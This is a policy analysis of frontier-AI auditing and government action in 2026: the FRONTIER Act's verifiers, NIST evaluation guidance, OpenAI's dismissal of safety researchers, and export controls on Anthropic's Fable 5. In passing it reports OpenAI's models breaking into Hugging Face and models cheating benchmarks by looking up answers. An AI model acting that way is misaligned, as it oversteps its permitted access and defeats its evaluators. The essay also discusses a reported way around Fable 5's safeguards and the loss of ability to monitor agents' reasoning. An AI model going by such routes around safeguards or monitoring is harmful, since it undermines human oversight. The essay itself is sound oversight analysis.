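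The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two kinds of audit. Auditors would check whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. For very large developers, they would also assess whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

| | Illinois | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
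|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance | Compliance with the developer's framework | Whether the risk controls are adequate |
| Who hires and pays | The developer | The developer, but payment can't depend on the result | The developer |
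| Who licenses the auditor | Nobody | Nobody | The Commerce Department |
| How often | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| After a bad finding | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | A fine of up to $1 million a day for breaking its own framework | A written response within 14 days |

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not have it rewritten before the department saw it. After the developer responded, the verifier would have seven days to say whether the proposed fixes were adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report that within a week.

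The July text would give the government few ways to act if a developer rejected a recommendation. It would fine a developer for refusing access or failing to respond, but not for declining to make a recommended change. If the verifier thought the danger was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for powers that the government could use earlier. The November revision would add such a power by letting the Commerce Department order a fix after notice and a hearing.

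Timing is another problem. Under the July text, very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed one that could take on a client. If the department licensed nobody, the duty would never begin. Yet the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on frontier developers. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying*, also from Trahan's office. That simple change would remove any advantage companies could gain from delay.

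### Would paid auditors compete to be lenient?

Bullock expects the Illinois system to decline. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who causes less trouble will win more business. The law asks for "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted auditing standards, but it doesn't explicitly let a state agency write more detailed rules. He argues that eventually only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit would deter developers from hiring an auditor who approves everything. He doesn't blame the law's drafters, because he thinks a single state lacks the capacity to run a technical programme for companies based elsewhere. He thinks a federal agency should license auditors and police their conflicts of interest.

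Fathom responds that competition can work if a verifier can lose its licence. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the July text, the Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Verifiers would have a good reason to record problems in writing, because a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had not made.

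Whether that is enough depends on how much business the verifier has to lose. In an invented example, each client brings a verifier $1 million in profit a year for ten years, or $10 million in total. An honest but harsh report has a 50% chance of driving the client away, so it costs the verifier $5 million on average. A lenient report keeps the client, but the verifier loses all its clients if the Commerce Department finds out and revokes its licence. With k clients, leniency pays whenever the chance of losing the licence is below

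5 / (10k) = 1 / (2k).

A verifier with five clients would be honest if the chance of revocation were above 10%, while one with a single client would need a chance above 50%. There are only a handful of very large developers, so a market with many competing verifiers would leave each with very few clients. More competition could therefore weaken the threat of revocation, as well as giving developers more lenient verifiers to choose from.

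The government can raise the chance of detection by having only some of the tests repeated. Suppose a verifier runs 20 tests and makes two of them too easy. If the Commerce Department picks five at random for someone else to repeat, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the easy tests is among them. With six, the chance is 52%, which is enough to deter even the verifier with one client if the repeat exposes the problem and the department always revokes the licence. The July text would let the department order assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The department would need some experts of its own to use that power well, so private verification would not remove the need for a capable government institute.

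The bill would also remove the one check that Bullock sees in the Illinois system. A licensed verifier would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The exception covers death or serious injury from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Few firms would assess a model if one mistake could expose them to a billion-dollar claim, but immunity would make public safety depend heavily on officials being willing to revoke licences. A legislature could instead limit damages to a multiple of the verifier's fee, which would keep some threat of a lawsuit without making the work uninsurable.

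The regulator could solve this more directly by assigning verifiers and paying them from a charge on developers. A verifier would then lose no income by writing a harsh report. The idea is fairly close to what Congress is considering, since the July text would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of their registration. Developers might reasonably object to opening their systems to a verifier they didn't trust, and letting them reject one candidate without giving reasons would partly meet that concern.

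Bullock and Fathom agree more than the argument about leniency suggests. Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", although he saw flaws in it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November.

### Official methods are unfinished

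Auditors can't follow generally accepted standards until such standards exist. In January 2026, CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, issued draft guidance titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). The draft asked for comments by 31 March, but NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

NIST's draft best practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the main advice is that evaluators should write down what they want to measure and whether the benchmark measures it directly or serves as a proxy. They should also report the uncertainty in their scores and guard against cheating, such as models looking up answers online. A lawyer could turn this advice into good questions for an expert witness. NIST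 has also published a statistical companion, AI 800-3, which uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how evaluators can estimate uncertainty more precisely.

Both documents concentrate on benchmarks that a computer can score. The draft acknowledges that these work best for stable tasks with answers that are easy to verify, and less well when the task changes or involves people. This focus leaves out much of the evidence a regulator would want about dangerous capabilities, such as uplift trials. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) has a similar gap. It excludes attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. For testing agents, it refers readers to other guidance, including NIST's draft and an example protocol from METR.

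In July 2026 NIST also launched a testing platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the platform grades models on data available only through the programme. Developers can't train on the questions beforehand, which should reduce leaked answers. The first tests are for models that interpret images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The platform doesn't yet offer secret cyber or biology tests, but it could become a useful template for them.

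The EU's requirement of "state of the art" evaluation stays current longer than a named benchmark, because a provider can't keep using a test after experts have abandoned it. But the vagueness that El Filali and Bedar criticise would make the requirement hard to enforce. If the Commission accused a provider of inadequate testing, it would first have to establish what the state of the art was at the time, and the provider could probably find an expert who disagreed.

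The FRONTIER Act would let each verifier propose its own methods. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues for this over putting technical standards in the statute, because the methods can improve along with the models. But a developer could choose the verifier with the easiest tests. The Commerce Department could prevent this by requiring every verifier to include a small set of common tests, which would also make their results comparable.

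### When access depends on goodwill

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, although no American law required it to. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the scope of the inquiry caused friction inside the company. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI agreed to a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact. The resulting report revealed the scale of the attack, though the investigators called their work "brief", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

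OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired to help analyse the Hugging Face records, and asked to see the three employees' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

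OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement to NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, the company said they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. In the statement quoted in the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out" and wrote that its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI also told staff that it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included continued cooperation with outside evaluators.

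The researchers call these reasons a pretext. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, although she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

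Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the researchers mishandled, and some of the Signal messages were set to disappear. The researchers had also criticized OpenAI publicly. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. The post could show that OpenAI tolerated dissent, or it could help explain why the company wanted to fire him.

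METR declined to comment on the dismissals. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it had not done so by late October, when METR published the results of its three-week exercise at the company. METR reported that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. Korbak says that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations, which could make an inquiry less useful even if the company formally allows it.

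In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. It told its employees to share information with METR, except for a few categories such as the design of its models. OpenAI's worry about the same kind of secret is reasonable, since a leaked design could save a competitor months of work, but Anthropic told its staff in advance what they could share. Korbak wants clear rules of this kind for all contact between employees and auditors.

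The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this goodwill with a legal right by requiring a very large developer to give its verifier access to staff and unredacted records. Refusing access could cost the developer $1 million a day, and its confidentiality rules would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets. But the July text would not protect an employee whom the company accused of telling the verifier too much. Congress could require developers to name an approved channel for employees to talk to verifiers, keep a record of those conversations, and give written reasons before dismissing anyone who takes part. Such a record could have helped show whether OpenAI's accusation against Korbak was true.

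## What happened when the US government acted on measured cyber capability

In 2026 the US government had to decide what to do about AI models with proven hacking ability. Several bills in Congress would create powers to license or block models, but the government did not have those powers, so it used an executive order, export controls and a request to a company.

### From a private decision to an executive order

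In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but argued that the model was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). It gave access to about 50 organisations, which could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. No law required Anthropic to restrict access. AISI's test on a simulated company network gave outsiders independent evidence of the model's capability, but Anthropic alone decided what level of capability was too dangerous for broad release. When Anthropic wanted to add another 70 organisations, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power.

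By early May officials were discussing whether the Pentagon should test the models that federal, state and local governments use. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described this as a reversal for an administration that had dismissed such measures. But President Trump called off a first signing of an executive order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Politico report that, under the original draft, the government would have asked for access to models up to 90 days before release.

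Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

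The order's 30 days come before the developer gives the model to trusted partners. News reports often describe them as coming before public release, which is later. At the growth rate AISI estimated in February, the cyber tasks that the best models can complete get about 16% longer in 30 days and 55% longer in 90. A developer therefore loses much less of its lead over competitors with the shorter period, but testers have less time to find a problem.

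### A legal category based on measured ability

The 2023 executive order, California's S.B. 53 and the European Union's presumption of systemic risk all start from the computation used to train a model. The definition of "covered frontier model" starts from a test result instead, so a small model that is very good at hacking could be covered, while a huge one that is bad at it would not be. This largely meets Newsom's objection to S.B. 1047, that a rule should depend on a system's actual risks. But the order that uses this term covers models only for their cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered for that reason.

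The category also imposes no duties. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer whose model crosses the threshold is invited to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

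### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected cyber defenders. Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either version, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

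The department acted outside the system the President had ordered ten days earlier. That system's benchmark was not due until August. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China.

Using an export-control letter to restrict access to a chatbot was legally doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights, and the Commerce Department ruled in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training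 another model on its answers. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the rules on software don't treat the possibility of reverse engineering as a release. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from every country. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court.

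### What the government knew

Most of the public evidence behind the order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon.

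Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, gave the government's account at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He testified that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Status |
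|---|---|---|
| The underlying model was very good at hacking | Anthropic's own description | Not in dispute |
| Someone had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic confirms this | Not in dispute, though its importance is |
| The finding gave users an ability they could not get from other models | None in public | Anthropic denies it |
| The government made its own technical assessment | Kessler's testimony, in which he pointed to CAISI | The assessment itself is not public |
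| Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House | A Wall Street Journal report | Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it |
| The administration wanted to punish Anthropic | An earlier dispute over military contracts | Speculation |

In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company asked the Pentagon for exemptions covering autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a critic of the administration's treatment of Anthropic, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the June order was aimed at the company or came from extreme caution about national security.

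The dispute over whether other models could do the same matters most, because it concerns marginal risk. Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It found that several could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could match Fable 5's one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, what Amazon found added almost nothing to what a criminal could already do. The government could have rebutted the claim by publishing a comparison, or by letting outside experts repeat Anthropic's tests in confidence.

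Officials still had a reason to worry, because only the safeguards kept the public from using the model's full hacking ability, and a small gap three days after release might have been a sign of a larger one. However, Anthropic reported that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a general way around them. That is fairly good evidence that such a method was hard to find, but it doesn't prove that none existed.

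Both sides agreed that the underlying model was powerful but disagreed about whether its safeguards were good enough. A capability benchmark would not have settled that disagreement, and the order's classified threshold measures only capability.

### How the restrictions ended

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had judged them all by one standard, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. These questions are a good checklist for using capability evidence fairly.

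Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June. Tech Policy Press quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did judge the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to see why the government had to withdraw the model, but CAISI's report is not available to confirm that judgment.

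Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, as conditions of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic accepted continuing duties that no statute imposed on it or its competitors.

### OpenAI's limited release

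While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access on 26 June. In OpenAI's own tests, the model was below the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company reported that Sol, the strongest version, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own. It also acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model. OpenAI objected to making this kind of government process a long-term default because the process kept the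 model from cyber defenders as well as everyone else.

CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the model went on general release on 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials, whose technical abilities impressed him, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This suggests the review did some good, but outsiders cannot tell whether the changes fixed a serious weakness because neither side has described them in enough detail.

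Officials and reporters also disagreed about whether OpenAI had been free to refuse. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But at the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. OpenAI's main competitor had just lost its best products for 19 days, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order.

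### A framework that only some companies have read

The White House finished its framework by the August deadline but would not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It does not classify the framework, which is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the framework on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies.

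Companies that were not at the briefing can't easily predict whether the government will want to review their models. Suppose a start-up's new model does slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on public hacking tests. The start-up doesn't know whether that puts it over the threshold, how long a review would take, or what the government may do with its trade secrets. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely left out developers of open-source models. These developers especially need early notice because they can't take a model back once people have downloaded it.

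Outsiders can't check the results either. A classified test can have too low a token limit or a poor scaffold, just like a public one, and fewer people could notice. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Companies don't have to say whether they took part. The public may also have lost an existing source of information. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order was being put into effect.

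The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications and networks, helps to develop the benchmark, and its director makes the determination. The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the general threshold or decides whether each model crosses it, but Hickok reads it as giving the director the final say on each model. An agency that helped write a test is badly placed to notice that the test is wrong. The NSA may also want early access to a model for its own work. Semafor's *View* argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start in attack and defence.

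### How much has to be secret?

There are good security reasons to classify the benchmark. As Hickok accepts, secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. If the tests use unpatched flaws, publishing them would help criminals. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of models' training data.

These reasons apply to the questions, methods and some of the results, but they don't explain why a company should have to guess how long a review lasts. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling".

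De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that security review before release is reasonable and proposes publishing the thresholds while keeping the methods secret. Export rules for encryption have long included a public threshold, the key length at which controls begin. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer chooses a key length, while a developer learns what a model can do only by testing it. A public category such as "can take over a well-defended company network without human help" would show developers what kind of ability matters, but some would still be unsure whether their models had it.

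De Mooy proposes a public screen, based on computation or capability, that developers could use to check whether to expect a review. Small companies would benefit most, because many could rule themselves out at once.

A few outside experts with security clearances could check the benchmark without revealing its questions. They could run it on models whose abilities they already know, then publish how often its results were wrong.

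The process also needs deadlines and a way to appeal. The order limits the government's access to 30 days but sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered. For an urgent restriction such as the one in June, a law could require written reasons within a few days and a hearing soon afterwards. The restriction would stay in force until the hearing. The developer's lawyers and experts could see the secret evidence if they had security clearances.

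So far the pressure to publish the framework has come from outside the government. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit over it on 3 September. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, has also asked for its release, as has a coalition from the left and right. The framework was still secret on 10 September, although OpenAI had by then submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, a process Altman called "productive".

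The administration has since relied more on the accord that six companies signed in September, which Trump called "morally binding". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The dates are public, so outsiders can at least see whether the companies meet them.

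### What the four views can take from it

People who want to wait for evidence can point out that the government acted on a demonstrated ability within weeks. But they can't be happy with how it used the evidence. Withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people is a drastic step, and the public record falls far short of the high standard of proof that Bommasani and colleagues wanted for such measures. The June order also has two of the features that Kapoor and Narayanan use to identify "extraordinary" intervention, since it was based on anticipated harm and bypassed ordinary lawmaking.

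The episode may also have made evidence harder to get. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that Anthropic had in effect made the legal case against itself by advertising how dangerous its model was. Other companies could conclude it is safer to say less about what their models can do.

Supporters of anticipatory rules see June as an example of what happens when a dangerous capability arrives before a suitable law. Officials used a power designed for exports, which blocked American defenders along with foreign spies. Earlier testing alone would not have prevented this, because the government had already tested Fable 5's safeguards before release. But there was no agreement on which test result should stop a launch.

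That is the strongest argument for conditional rules. Anthropic observed that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a way around a model's safeguards. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria: how much ability the technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's account of the June finding is accurate, the finding would have scored low on at least the first two. A law could attach a response to each level of severity, such as a repair within a week for a moderate problem and suspension for the worst. But companies that would be subject to the scale should not have the final word on it. The executive order also shows that a conditional rule can have a test, a threshold and a decision-maker and still give developers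 little guidance if all the details are secret.

Liability had almost no part in these events, because nobody had shown that the finding injured anyone. Supporters of liability can fairly reply that a damages rule would not have taken a useful model away from everyone over a disputed risk. But it also would not have stopped a first serious attack if the government's fears had been right. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a new federal task force is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies. If the task force wants courts to do more, secrecy will be a problem for them too. A bank suing over a cyberattack would struggle to obtain a classified test result showing that the developer had been warned, and a developer that passed the test would struggle to use the result in its defence.
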